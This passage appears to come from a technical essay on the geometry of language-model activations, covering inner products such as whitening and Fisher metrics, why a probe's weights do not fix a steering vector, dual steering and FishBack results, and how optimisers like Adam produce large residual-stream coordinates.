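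The main drawback of the pullback is the amount of computation it requires. A covariance can be computed once and reused, but G must be recomputed for every activation. Multiplying G by one vector takes one forward pass that carries derivatives and one backward pass, without storing J. Picozzi could fit the full calculations on a GPU for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

### Combining activations and gradients

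Whitening measures how much activations vary along a direction, and the pullback metric measures how strongly the output responds to changes along it. A direction influences the network's behaviour only if activations vary along it and the output responds to that variation. The local interaction basis, which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research introduced in 2024, combines both measures.

Let J now contain the derivatives of the next layer's activations with respect to this layer's, and let M = E[J^T J] be the average of J^T J over the data. Whitening this layer's activations leaves the choice of rotation open, and the method uses a rotation that makes M diagonal.

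Together, M and Σ_h determine a basis, which an inner product alone cannot do. If this layer's basis changes while the next layer's coordinates stay fixed, M becomes A^-T M A^-1 and Σ_h becomes AΣ_hA^T. Their product Σ_h M then becomes A Σ_h M A^-1, which is how a linear map from V to V transforms. The product's eigenvalues therefore stay the same, and its eigenvectors transform like activations. If the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors identify d directions that do not depend on the basis.

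Each eigenvalue depends on both how much the activations vary along a direction and how much that direction affects the next layer. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a squared effect of 0.01 per unit on the next layer, while another has a variance of 1 and a squared effect of 4. Principal component analysis ranks the first direction higher. The eigenvalues of Σ_h M are 1 and 4, so the local interaction basis ranks the second higher.

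M still depends on the next layer's inner product, because J^T J adds up squared changes in that layer's coordinates. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) also tests a global version that takes derivatives of the final layer instead, so M then depends on the final layer's inner product. Replacing J^T J with the pullback Fisher metric J^T H J would remove this dependence.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows that in a network with no nonlinear functions, the local interaction basis amounts to a singular value decomposition, and each feature in one layer affects only one feature in the next. This one-to-one relationship isn't guaranteed in real networks. In experiments on a transformer trained to do modular addition and on Tinystories-1M, a language model with about a million parameters, the local and global versions of the method found similar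 features, and neither was clearly easier to interpret. These models were tiny, so the results are little evidence about whether the method would help with large ones.

The table lists these metrics and the dot product that RMSNorm supplies. All except the local interaction basis are inner products on activations, although the Fisher metrics can give some directions zero length.

| Metric | Data needed | Constant or varying? | Question it answers |
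|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product in an RMSNorm stream (after centring, for LayerNorm) | None | Constant | How do two stream vectors compare in the geometry that the norm uses? |
| Whitening, Σ_h^-1 | Many more activations than dimensions | Constant for a given collection of text | How large is a difference compared with ordinary variation? |
| Causal inner product, Σ_u on activations and Σ_u^-1 on dual vectors | Unembedding matrix | Constant | How much does a change spread out the logits, counting all tokens equally? |
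| Output Fisher metric, H | Unembedding matrix and one prediction | Varies with the final activation | How much does a small change at the last layer alter this prediction? |
| Pullback Fisher metric, J^T H J | The same, plus derivatives through the later layers | Varies with the activation and its context | How much does a small change at an earlier layer alter this prediction? |
| Average of J^T H J | Derivatives for many contexts | Constant for a given set of contexts | How much does a small change alter predictions on average? |
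| Local interaction basis, from Σ_h and M | Activations and derivatives for many contexts | Constant for a given collection of text | Which directions both vary and affect the next layer? |

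## Can a probe direction be used to steer?

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its output. Someone who has trained a probe to detect French text might add the probe's weights β to an activation, hoping to get French output. But β is a dual vector, and anything added to an activation has to be a vector in V. From the probe, we learn only that adding a candidate vector δ changes the probe's score by β^T δ. Requiring a particular change in score puts one equation on the d entries of δ, so many vectors raise the score by the same amount, and they can have very different side effects.

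### Why a probe does not determine a steering vector

Yao and colleagues proved that, in two or more dimensions, no nonzero rule for turning dual vectors into vectors is consistent with every change of basis. The earlier two-dimensional argument extends to higher dimensions because, for any nonzero vector v, some change of basis leaves β unchanged but moves v. It can double v if β^T v is zero, and otherwise it can add to v a nonzero vector with a score of zero.

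In one dimension, the identity is the only change of basis that leaves a nonzero β unchanged, and the rule f(β) = c/β works for any constant c. In the shopping example, β is the price of the only good, c is a budget, and c/β is how much of the good you can buy. With two goods, you can spend the same budget on many different baskets, and the prices don't determine which one to choose.

An inner product G can make the choice. Among all vectors that raise the score by ρ, we can take the one with the smallest squared length δ^T Gδ. At the minimum, Gδ must be a multiple of β, which gives

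δ = ρ G^-1 β / (β^T G^-1 β).

When the basis changes by A, G^-1 becomes AG^-1 A^T, so G^-1 β becomes AG^-1 β, which is how a vector transforms. Each inner product from the previous section therefore has its own steering vector.

| Inner product on activations | Steering direction for probe β | What the choice keeps small |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | β | Length in the stored coordinates |
| Whitening, Σ_h^-1 | Σ_h β | Size relative to ordinary variation |
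| Causal inner product, Σ_u | Σ_u^-1 β | Spread of the logit changes over the vocabulary |
| Output Fisher metric, H | H^-1 β | Change in this prediction, for a small step |
| Pullback Fisher metric, J^T HJ | (J^T HJ)^-1 β | The same, for a step at an earlier layer |

Adding the probe's weights to an activation amounts to choosing the dot product as the inner product. In an RMSNorm stream this gives a consistent direction, because the allowed changes of basis are rotations, reflections and an overall scale. The length is still arbitrary. If a change of basis doubles every activation, it halves the probe's weights, so adding those weights raises the score by a quarter as much as before.

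### Decoder weights and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers had the same problem when they trained linear decoders on brain recordings and wanted to know which regions carried the signal. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that large weights don't reliably identify these regions, because a decoder also gives weight to sources without signal if they help cancel correlated noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. The result, Σ_h β, is called the pattern, and up to scale it is the steering vector that whitening selects.

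*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, illustrates the difference with two measurements. The first is the signal y minus noise n, and the second is n alone, so the activation is h = (y − n, n). The probe β = (1, 1) recovers y exactly. If y has variance 1, n has variance 4 and the two are uncorrelated, Σ_h has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 4). The pattern is then Σ_h β = (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the probe.

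To raise y by 1 along the probe direction, we add (0.5, 0.5), which also raises n by 0.5. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises y by 1 without changing n. After the change of basis diag(3, 1), the probe becomes (1/3, 1), and the multiple of it that raises y by 1 is (0.3, 0.9). In the old coordinates this is (0.1, 0.9), so n now rises by 0.9. The pattern becomes (3, 0), which has the same effect as before.

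With enough probes, the covariance is unnecessary. Let the columns of W be d linearly independent probes. For several probes at once, the rule is Σ_h W Σ_s^-1, as *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* writes it, where Σ_s is the covariance of the scores. Since Σ_s = W^T Σ_h W, the patterns are

Σ_h W (W^T Σ_h W)^-1 = W^-T.

*A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* uses this inverse transpose directly. Adding a column of W^-T to the activation raises one probe's score by 1 and leaves the other d − 1 scores unchanged. In the example, including (0, 1) as a probe for n gives (1, 0) as the steering vector for y, without any data. A single probe doesn't determine a steering vector because it doesn't specify what should stay fixed.

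The difference between the average activations of two classes, D = μ_1 − μ_0, is already in V and becomes AD under a change of basis. It is closely related to the pattern. If the label is 0 or 1 and a fraction π of the examples have label 1, the covariance between the activation and the label is π(1 − π)D. An unpenalised least-squares probe is Σ_h^-1 times this covariance, so

Σ_h β = π(1 − π)D.

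Correcting such a probe with Haufe and colleagues' rule recovers the difference in means, which we could have computed without training a probe. For logistic regression, the corrected direction generally differs from the difference in means.

Both also include anything that happens to vary with the concept in the data. If y and n have a covariance of 0.5 in the example, the pattern becomes (0.5, 0.5), and steering along it raises n as much as steering along the probe did. If most of the French texts in a dataset are about cooking, the difference in means for French will probably also steer towards cooking.

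### A pipeline that moves between the two spaces

In 2023, Li and others introduced inference-time intervention, a method for making language models answer more truthfully. They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, chose the heads whose probes best predicted truthfulness, and added a vector to those heads' outputs during generation. According to Yao and colleagues, Li and others compared three directions for this vector: the probe's weights, the difference in means between truthful and untruthful examples, and a direction found without labels. Choosing the heads only requires pairing probes with activations, but using a probe's weights as the added vector treats an element of V* as an element of V.

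The method scales the chosen direction to length 1, then multiplies it by a strength α and by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. Yao and colleagues show that the vector it adds to the activations transforms correctly under rotations, reflections and overall scaling.

For the probe's weights, part of this calibration holds in every basis. The unit direction is β/|β|, and the standard deviation along it is that of the score β^T h divided by |β|. Adding the vector therefore raises the score by exactly α standard deviations of the score, whatever the coordinates. The coordinates affect only what else changes. For the difference in means the reverse is true, because the direction is the same in every basis but the length is not. Writing s for the standard deviation of β^T h, the vector

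αs D/(β^T D)

has neither problem, because it takes its direction from the means and its length from the probe.

Before W_O, a head's output is a weighted average of its value vectors, and the architecture allows any invertible change of basis there. Two copies of a model that differ only in this basis give identical answers, but they could respond differently to the same method of steering with probe weights.

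Removing a direction from activations also involves both spaces. In a 2024 study of how models refuse requests, Arditi and others added a difference in means r to activations in some experiments and projected the same r out in others. The projection, h − r(r^T h)/(r^T r), uses the dot product to measure how much of r an activation contains. In the two-dimensional example, projecting out the pattern (1, 0) turns (y − n, n) into (0, n), and the probe's score is then n. If we measure the amount with the probe instead, we subtract y(1, 0) and get (−n, n), which has a score of 0. Both edits remove y, but after the projection, any later component that computes this score gets the noise n in place of the signal y.

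Even with the correct type of vector, the units of the steering coefficient can be unclear. Yao and colleagues note that contrastive activation addition, a difference-in-means method, equalises the lengths of its vectors across behaviours but not across layers, although residual stream vectors grow with depth. Activation addition, another such method, does not normalise its vectors. A coefficient of 5 can therefore add vectors of quite different lengths.

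### Dual steering

*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, the 2026 paper in which Park and colleagues objected to adding probes to activations, proposes adding them in the dual space instead. For a final activation h, the average unembedding row under the model's prediction, ū(h), is a dual vector, so a probe can be added to it. Dual steering looks for a new activation h' with

ū(h') = ū(h) + tβ,

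where t sets the strength. The map from h to ū(h) doesn't contradict Yao and colleagues' proposition, because it uses the unembedding rows as well as h. A small step δ changes ū by about Hδ, where H is the output Fisher metric, so to first order the rule moves the activation along H^-1 β.

For example, suppose the only tokens a model can output after "He is my" are "mother", "father" and "friend". Their unembedding rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and their probabilities are 0.01, 0.81 and 0.18. The probe β = (1, −1) gives the log-odds of "mother" against "father". We want to make these two tokens equally likely.

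If we add a multiple of β to the activation, we multiply the softmax weight of "mother" by some factor and divide the weight of "father" by the same factor. A factor of 9 brings both to 0.09, while "friend" keeps its weight of 0.18. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so "friend" is now the most likely token. Dual steering instead adds 0.4β to ū = (0.01, 0.81), which gives (0.41, 0.41). The probabilities are then 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, so the probability of "friend" has not changed.

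The plain method also depends on the basis. Consider the change of basis diag(3, 1). If the embeddings are untied, it only moves a factor between the final norm's gains and the unembedding, so the model's predictions without steering stay the same. But adding multiples of the transformed probe until the two tokens are equally likely now raises the probability of "friend" to about 0.85, while dual steering still leaves it at 0.18.

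Park and colleagues prove that dual steering changes the prediction as little as possible for a given score. Among all activations h' with score β^T h' = c, the closest prediction to the original is the one that minimizes the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one. The gradient of this divergence with respect to h' is ū(h') − ū(h). At the minimum it must be a multiple of β, which is the dual steering rule.

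Their theorem on side effects needs more assumptions. It divides the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". The off-target distribution treats each pair as a single outcome. The theorem says that dual steering changes this distribution as little as possible, provided that:

- The probe gives the exact probability of the concept at every activation, not only at those like its training data.
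- Every pair has the same odds, at the starting activation and at every activation with the target score. If "mother" is three times as likely as "father", then "sister" must be three times as likely as "brother".
- A closest prediction with the target score exists.

Under these conditions, the total divergence is

m × (divergence of the concept) + (divergence of the off-target distribution),

where m is the probability that the original prediction gives to all the pairs together. The target score determines the first term, so minimising the total minimises the second.

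Adding a difference in means directly to an activation solves a version of this problem with the divergence reversed, from the new prediction to the old one. The factor m is then the pairs' total probability *after* steering. Steering can therefore reduce the total by moving probability from the pairs to unrelated tokens, as happened with "friend".

ū can't leave the region spanned by averages of the unembedding rows, and H is nearly singular when the model is confident. If only "father" and "uncle" have non-negligible probability, no small step changes ū in the direction from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues therefore add 0.005 times the identity to H and take many small steps, recalculating H each time. Adding the identity makes the steps depend partly on the dot product again.

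The paper tests dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. The Gemma tests used more than 300 token pairs, covering three verb endings and English-to-French changes, with contexts from 10,000 web texts. Steering continued until the concept's probability reached 0.9999. Both methods reached the target concept, but dual steering better preserved the pairs' total probability, the off-target distribution and the ranking of off-target outcomes. The paper plots these comparisons but doesn't give average effect sizes.

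Its individual examples resemble the "friend" calculation. When Gemma continued a sentence ending in "to build and", plain steering towards third-person verbs moved probability to the unrelated token "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Plain steering of MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog temporarily ranked an image containing both animals first.

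The choice of probes complicates the comparison. Park and colleagues used two: the difference between average activations, which is a vector in V, and the difference between average values of ū, which is a dual vector. Their main plots steer with the dual vector, so plain steering is the only method there that adds an object of the wrong type. When the probe is the difference between activations, plain steering gets the right type and dual steering gets the wrong one. Plain steering then often preserved the pairs' total probability and kept the off-target divergence low, but dual steering still disturbed the rankings less. A fairer test would give plain steering a vector and dual steering a dual vector.

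The theorem's assumption about the probe also failed in these tests. At a given score, dual-steered activations usually had lower log-odds for the concept than activations from real contexts. This weakens the theoretical guarantee but doesn't change the measured differences between the methods.

### Steering at earlier layers

Researchers usually steer in the middle of a network, so they have to pull the output Fisher metric H back through the later layers. This gives the metric G = J^T HJ, where J is the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) starts with a probe β on the final activation. A small step δ at the earlier layer changes the probe's score by about β^T Jδ, so the corresponding dual vector at that layer is q = J^T β. For a given small change in the score, the step that changes the output distribution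 least is along G^-1 q.

G has many eigenvalues close to zero, so they solve with G + αI instead, setting α to the median positive eigenvalue. The resulting direction can raise the score very slowly, so they keep only its part orthogonal to q and combine that with q. The combined direction is at a fixed angle from q, about 73 degrees in GPT-2 small and 60 degrees in two larger models. They repeat this for 30 steps. The direction they finally add is thus a compromise between the uncorrected and corrected probes.

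They tested three changes of verb ending, such as "run" to "runs", by steering each context to concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At each level they measured the KL divergence among tokens unrelated to the concept. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 mean that FishBack changed the distribution over unrelated tokens less. It covers four layers of GPT-2 small and an early and a middle layer of each larger model.

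| Alternative | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (contrastive activation addition) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| FishBack with the identity in place of G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five existing methods, chosen for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison with the identity is the most informative because the identity version also recalculates q for each context and differs from FishBack only in leaving out the correction. It did worse than FishBack in 80% of cases on GPT-2 small, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. The existing methods add one fixed direction in every context, so FishBack could beat them without having a better metric.

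These ratios include only cases where both methods reached the target probability. On Qwen, the identity version reached 23% to 36% of its targets, depending on the layer, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack. The ratio of 2.45 therefore describes an unusual minority of cases. At layer 11 of GPT-2 small, though, the identity version reached all of its targets and FishBack reached 91%.

Wang and colleagues also tried the output Fisher metric H at the earlier layers without pulling it back. H measures the effect of changing the final activation, so it is the wrong metric for activations at those layers. It gave higher off-target divergence than FishBack at every layer of GPT-2 small and Qwen, with median ratios from 1.35 to 3.56. On GPT-2 small, the identity worked better than H at three of the four layers.

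### When the uncorrected direction is good enough

Plain probe directions often work reasonably well. On GPT-2 small the identity version reached every target, and its median off-target divergence was only 30% above FishBack's. The algebra explains when this should happen. For small steps that raise the score equally, the cost of moving along q relative to the cheapest direction is

R = (q^T Gq)(q^T G^-1 q)/(q^T q)².

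Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of G, and let w_i be the share of q's squared length along each eigenvector. Then

R = (Σ_i w_i λ_i)(Σ_i w_i/λ_i).

R equals 1 if q lies along a single eigenvector or if all the eigenvalues are equal. In either case, G^-1 q points in the same direction as q, so q needs no correction. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 100 and q's squared length is split equally between their eigenvectors, R is 50.5 × 0.505, or about 25.5. If 99% of the squared length lies along one of the two eigenvectors, R is only about 2.

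The "friend" example shows why this holds only for small steps. If all three tokens start with a probability of 1/3, then β = (1, −1) is an eigenvector of H, so plain and dual steering begin in the same direction. But H changes along the way. By the time "mother" is nine times as likely as "father", plain steering has lowered "friend" from 0.33 to 0.23, while dual steering has kept it at 0.33.

FishBack's advantage nearly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Wang and colleagues compared it with six alternatives on three concepts, which gave 18 comparisons per layer. After correction for multiple testing, only 1 of 18 was significant at layer 24 of Llama and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen. All 18 were significant at Qwen's middle layer.

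They attribute this partly to G's eigenvalues becoming more even. G's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, was about 40 times smaller at Qwen's deepest tested layer than at its earliest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama the number of significant comparisons fell from 10 at layer 16 to 1 at layer 24, while the condition number barely changed, from about 4,000 to 3,900. A condition number of 3,900 also allows R to be as high as about 975.

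The way q divides among the eigenvectors may explain more of FishBack's advantage over the identity version. At the deepest tested layers of Llama and Qwen, the advantage was larger when the concept direction lay more along directions that strongly affect the output, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62. At the early layers the correlations were close to zero, and at the last tested layer of GPT-2 small the correlation was −0.41, which Wang and colleagues don't explain.

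An uncorrected vector can also work well while pointing in quite a different direction from the best one, which changes the output least for the same effect on the score. If e is the difference between the two vectors, the uncorrected vector changes the output by an extra ½e^T Ge, which is almost zero when e lies along directions that hardly affect the output. In the larger models, most of G's effect was concentrated in about 3 to 6 of the 4,096 dimensions, so a vector can differ from the best one in many directions and still work almost as well. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they will affect the prediction differently, even at a reading point where the cosine is gauge invariant.

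## Does training pick out coordinates that the architecture leaves free?

Training is more likely to produce some sets of weights than others, even among the equivalent sets that the symmetry argument treats as equally good descriptions of a model. The starting weights come from a particular distribution, most optimisers process each entry of a weight matrix separately, and weight decay favours small weights by shrinking them slightly at every step. An analyst could therefore accept that rescaling the weights by hand changes the cosine between two keys, but argue that the coordinates training produced may contain information that the rescaled copy has lost.

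### How optimisers treat equivalent weights

Under plain gradient descent (SGD), two equivalent copies of a model related by a rotation stay related by it throughout training, but copies related by a stretch generally do not. If one copy has query weights W_Q with gradient g, and the other has query weights ΛW_Q, the second copy's gradient is Λ^-T g, so a step of size η gives ΛW_Q − ηΛ^-T g. This equals Λ(W_Q − ηg), the transformed version of the original step, for every g only if Λ is orthogonal. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) makes the same point about rotations of the residual stream.

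Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, lacks even rotational symmetry. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry. If the gradient is (1, 0.1), Adam moves against (1, 1), whereas SGD moves against (1, 0.1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again moves against (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The two Adam steps are 45 degrees apart, although the function and its gradient are the same.

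In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) measured the effect inside attention heads by training pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. One model in each pair started with a rotated copy of the other's query and key weights, so the two initially computed the same function, and both saw the same data in the same order. Control pairs differed only by a perturbation of size 10^-7, which shows how far tiny numerical errors alone drive two models apart.

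After one step of Adam, the logits of the rotated pairs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pairs. By the end of training, the query-key forms within the rotated pairs were 56% apart in relative Frobenius distance. W_QK doesn't depend on the coordinates inside a head, so the two models in a pair had learned different things. With SGD, or with a version of Adam that divides every entry by one shared number, the rotated pairs differed no more than the controls. So with standard Adam, what a head learns depends partly on the coordinates that initialisation picks at random.

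Some changes of coordinates, including reordering and sign flips, give the same result whether they are made before or after an Adam step. If the starting weights are independent draws from one symmetric distribution, reordering the residual stream's coordinates also doesn't change how likely any starting point is. So for every run in which coordinate 10 ends up unusually large, there is an equally likely run in which coordinate 500 does. Training can therefore consistently make *some* coordinates large, but which ones depends on the random seed.

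### Large coordinates in the residual stream

A basis is privileged if its coordinates have properties that random directions lack. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why the residual stream seems to have one. Earlier work had found a few coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. In a 200-million-parameter Anthropic model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch.

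To measure alignment with the coordinates, they used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is useful here because it changes under rotation. If a model stored its features along random directions, the entries of an activation would look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. If one coordinate dominates, the kurtosis is close to the number of coordinates. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high kurtosis is evidence of alignment with the coordinates, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule it out.

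They then tested possible causes:

- **LayerNorm** depends on the coordinates through its centring and its separate gains. Replacing it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain left the large coordinates in place.
- **Rounding errors** could make it useful to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss.
- **Rounding errors during training** could have the same effect. To test this, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models reached essentially the same loss as the original.

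In the rotated models, when all the layers shared one rotation, the stream's kurtosis was about 3, but undoing the rotation to recover the coordinates in which the layers worked brought the heavy tails back. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails were small everywhere. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the alignment to Adam, the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depended on the coordinates, while allowing for an unidentified mechanism.

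Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimisers directly and built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. Most of their models used a modified softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which lets a head's attention weights add up to less than one. The table shows results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

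| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | RMSNorm, one gain | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (scales by squared gradients only) | Modified | RMSNorm, one gain | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | Modified | RMSNorm, one gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | Modified | RMSNorm, one gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
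| OrthoAdam | Modified | RMSNorm, one gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | RMSNorm, one gain | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | LayerNorm | 188 | 26.6 |

The first five rows are evidence that Adam contributes to large coordinates, and they show that a model can perform well without them. The last three show that Adam isn't the only cause. With an ordinary softmax or separate gains, the large coordinates returned even though the optimiser worked in a random basis. In longer runs with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis on tokens after the first from 142 to 20 in a GPT-2 model, but had no effect in a Llama-style model of the same size (170 with and without it).

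Separate gains don't let a network compute anything new, because the next weight matrix can absorb them. But each gain is a parameter tied to one coordinate, and this may be enough for training to single out some coordinates. Elhage and colleagues' finding that LayerNorm wasn't responsible for large coordinates shows only that removing separate gains isn't sufficient to prevent them under Adam. Removing the gains may still be necessary under other optimisers.

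Results with Muon, a newer optimiser, are also mixed. Muon replaces the averaged gradient matrix with one whose nonzero singular values are all 1, and Singh shows that rotation doesn't affect this rule. According to *S2D* (2026), models trained with Muon still have large outliers. Adam could still be causing them, because Muon usually trains only the weight matrices and leaves the embeddings and gains to Adam. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained with Muon on a trillion tokens, that tolerated 4-bit storage much better than an Adam-trained one. The Muon model also had a single-gain norm and an extra projection after the embedding, so we can't tell how much the optimiser contributed. *μnit Scaling* (2025) found that a different scheme for scaling weights removed outliers from the inputs to attention and MLP layers in models of 1 to 13 billion parameters,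 but didn't identify the mechanism.

Other researchers think large coordinates are useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they let a model rescale its activations, because a large coordinate raises the root-mean-square size and so makes the other coordinates smaller after the norm. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that very large activations regulate gradients during training. A norm also divides gradients by the size of the activation, so a large activation reduces the gradient passing back through the norm.

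Both effects depend on the length of the activation and would work just as well if the large component lay along a random direction. They can explain why a model has a large component, but not why it lines up with a coordinate. The optimiser and the gains can explain that alignment, so these functional explanations are compatible with the argument that Adam is responsible for it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which follows such activations through training, also concludes that the alignment comes from the optimiser.

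Adam doesn't need the alignment to work well, at least on the stream. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the stream's coordinates, and their models performed no worse. But *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that Adam trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 much worse after a rotation that mixed all the parameters together, so Adam does benefit from some of the structure in the stored weights.

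### Do single coordinates carry meaning?

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes the much stronger claim that the sign of each stored coordinate encodes content and its size encodes confidence, and that researchers can therefore read features without looking for special directions.

The method takes 50 example tokens from a category, such as animals, and finds the coordinates whose signs best separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. It then scores any token by counting how many of those signs it matches. Nalagatla tested 175 categories in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, was between 0.975 and 0.993.

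Several controls support the finding that the models represent these categories. Random sets of 50 tokens scored lower than every real category. In untrained copies of two models, the method detected none of the 175 categories. Flipping the signs of a category's coordinates near the end of the network lowered the logits of its tokens by 5 to 24. Flipping the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect, and neither did flipping another category's coordinates, excluding any that the two categories shared.

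None of these controls compares the stored coordinates with randomly rotated ones, and much of the evidence would look similar after a rotation. Two vectors at an angle θ have opposite signs along a randomly chosen axis with probability θ/π, because their signs differ only when the plane perpendicular to the axis passes between them. The fraction of matching signs therefore gives an estimate of the angle in almost any basis. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so they agree on about 67% of signs, compared with 50% for orthogonal vectors. With 2,560 coordinates, random variation in these percentages is only about one percentage point.

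The same applies to predictions made from signs alone. When Nalagatla replaced every entry of the final activation with its sign, the expected token stayed in the top five for 60% to 93% of prompts. If the entries look normally distributed, as they do after a random rotation, the cosine between an activation and its list of signs is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Dominant coordinates lower this cosine, so rotating the activation before taking signs might even improve the predictions.

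Nalagatla also reports that the signs of different coordinates are nearly independent, with an average mutual information below 0.006 bits per pair. This average is a weak test for redundancy when there are thousands of coordinates. Suppose the activations had a normal distribution confined to a random 100-dimensional subspace of the 2,560 dimensions. The coordinates would be heavily redundant, but a typical pair would have a correlation of only about 0.1, and the average mutual information between signs would be about 0.003 bits.

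In the sign-flipping experiment, flipping the signs that match a category suppresses the concept. This subtracts a vector from the activation, and an analyst could look for a similar vector in a rotated basis. Supporting the claim about coordinates would require rotating the activations, repeating the search and finding that the best single coordinates separate the categories less well than in the stored basis, where the best one has an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.84. The coordinates that represent a category also change between layers, overlapping no more than chance, so a coordinate doesn't keep one meaning through the network.

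### What weight decay does to queries and keys

Weight decay distinguishes between copies of a head related by a stretch, which are the copies in which cosines between keys differ. Rotations don't affect weight decay, because they leave the sum of a matrix's squared entries unchanged.

Suppose training minimises the loss plus a multiple of ‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖². Among all the equivalent weights ΛW_Q and Λ^-T W_K, the loss is the same, so the penalty alone decides. Write S_Q = W_Q W_Q^T, S_K = W_K W_K^T and P = Λ^T Λ. The penalty is then

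‖ΛW_Q‖² + ‖Λ^-T W_K‖² = tr(P S_Q) + tr(P^-1 S_K).

Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

S_Q = P^-1 S_K P^-1, or P S_Q P = S_K.

Multiplying on the left by Λ^-T and on the right by Λ^-1 turns this into ΛS_QΛ^T = Λ^-T S_K Λ^-1. The left side is the new W_Q W_Q^T and the right side is the new W_K W_K^T, so at the minimum

W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T.

Weights with this property are called balanced. If W_Q and W_K have full rank, the penalty is strictly convex in P, so only one P minimizes it. This determines Λ up to a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change any cosine.

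For example, let W_Q = diag(1/3, 1) and W_K = diag(3, 1), so that W_QK is the identity. The penalty is about 11.1. The stream vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. The balanced weights for the same W_QK are two identity matrices. Their penalty is 4, and the cosine between the keys is 0.

Balance gives the cosine between keys a definite meaning. In balanced weights, W_K^T W_K is the positive square root of W_QK^T W_QK, so the dot product of the keys of two stream vectors y and y' is

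y^T (W_QK^T W_QK)^½ y'.

The formula no longer depends on the coordinates inside the head, but it still uses the residual stream's dot product and depends on how the model divides scale between the norm's gains and the weights. An analyst can balance any plain attention head by computing Λ, however it was trained.

With RoPE, the only stretch available is one scaling for each rotary plane. Let a_j be the combined norm of the two rows of W_Q that belong to plane j, and let b_j be the same for W_K. Scaling the keys by r and the queries by 1/r gives a penalty of a_j²/r² + r²b_j², which is smallest when r² = a_j/b_j. The query rows and key rows of each plane then have equal combined norms. This gives 32 conditions for a head of width 64 and leaves one rotation per plane. Again, these rotations don't affect the cosine between whole keys.

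Minimising the penalty is an idealisation, but under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights do move towards balance. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W_QK, and let λ be the strength of the decay. The weights then change at the rates

dW_Q/dt = −W_K G^T − λW_Q and dW_K/dt = −W_Q G − λW_K.

The terms containing G contribute equally to the changes in W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T, so they cancel in the difference between the two. Weight decay shrinks this difference in proportion to e^(−2λt). Without weight decay, the difference keeps the value set by the starting weights.

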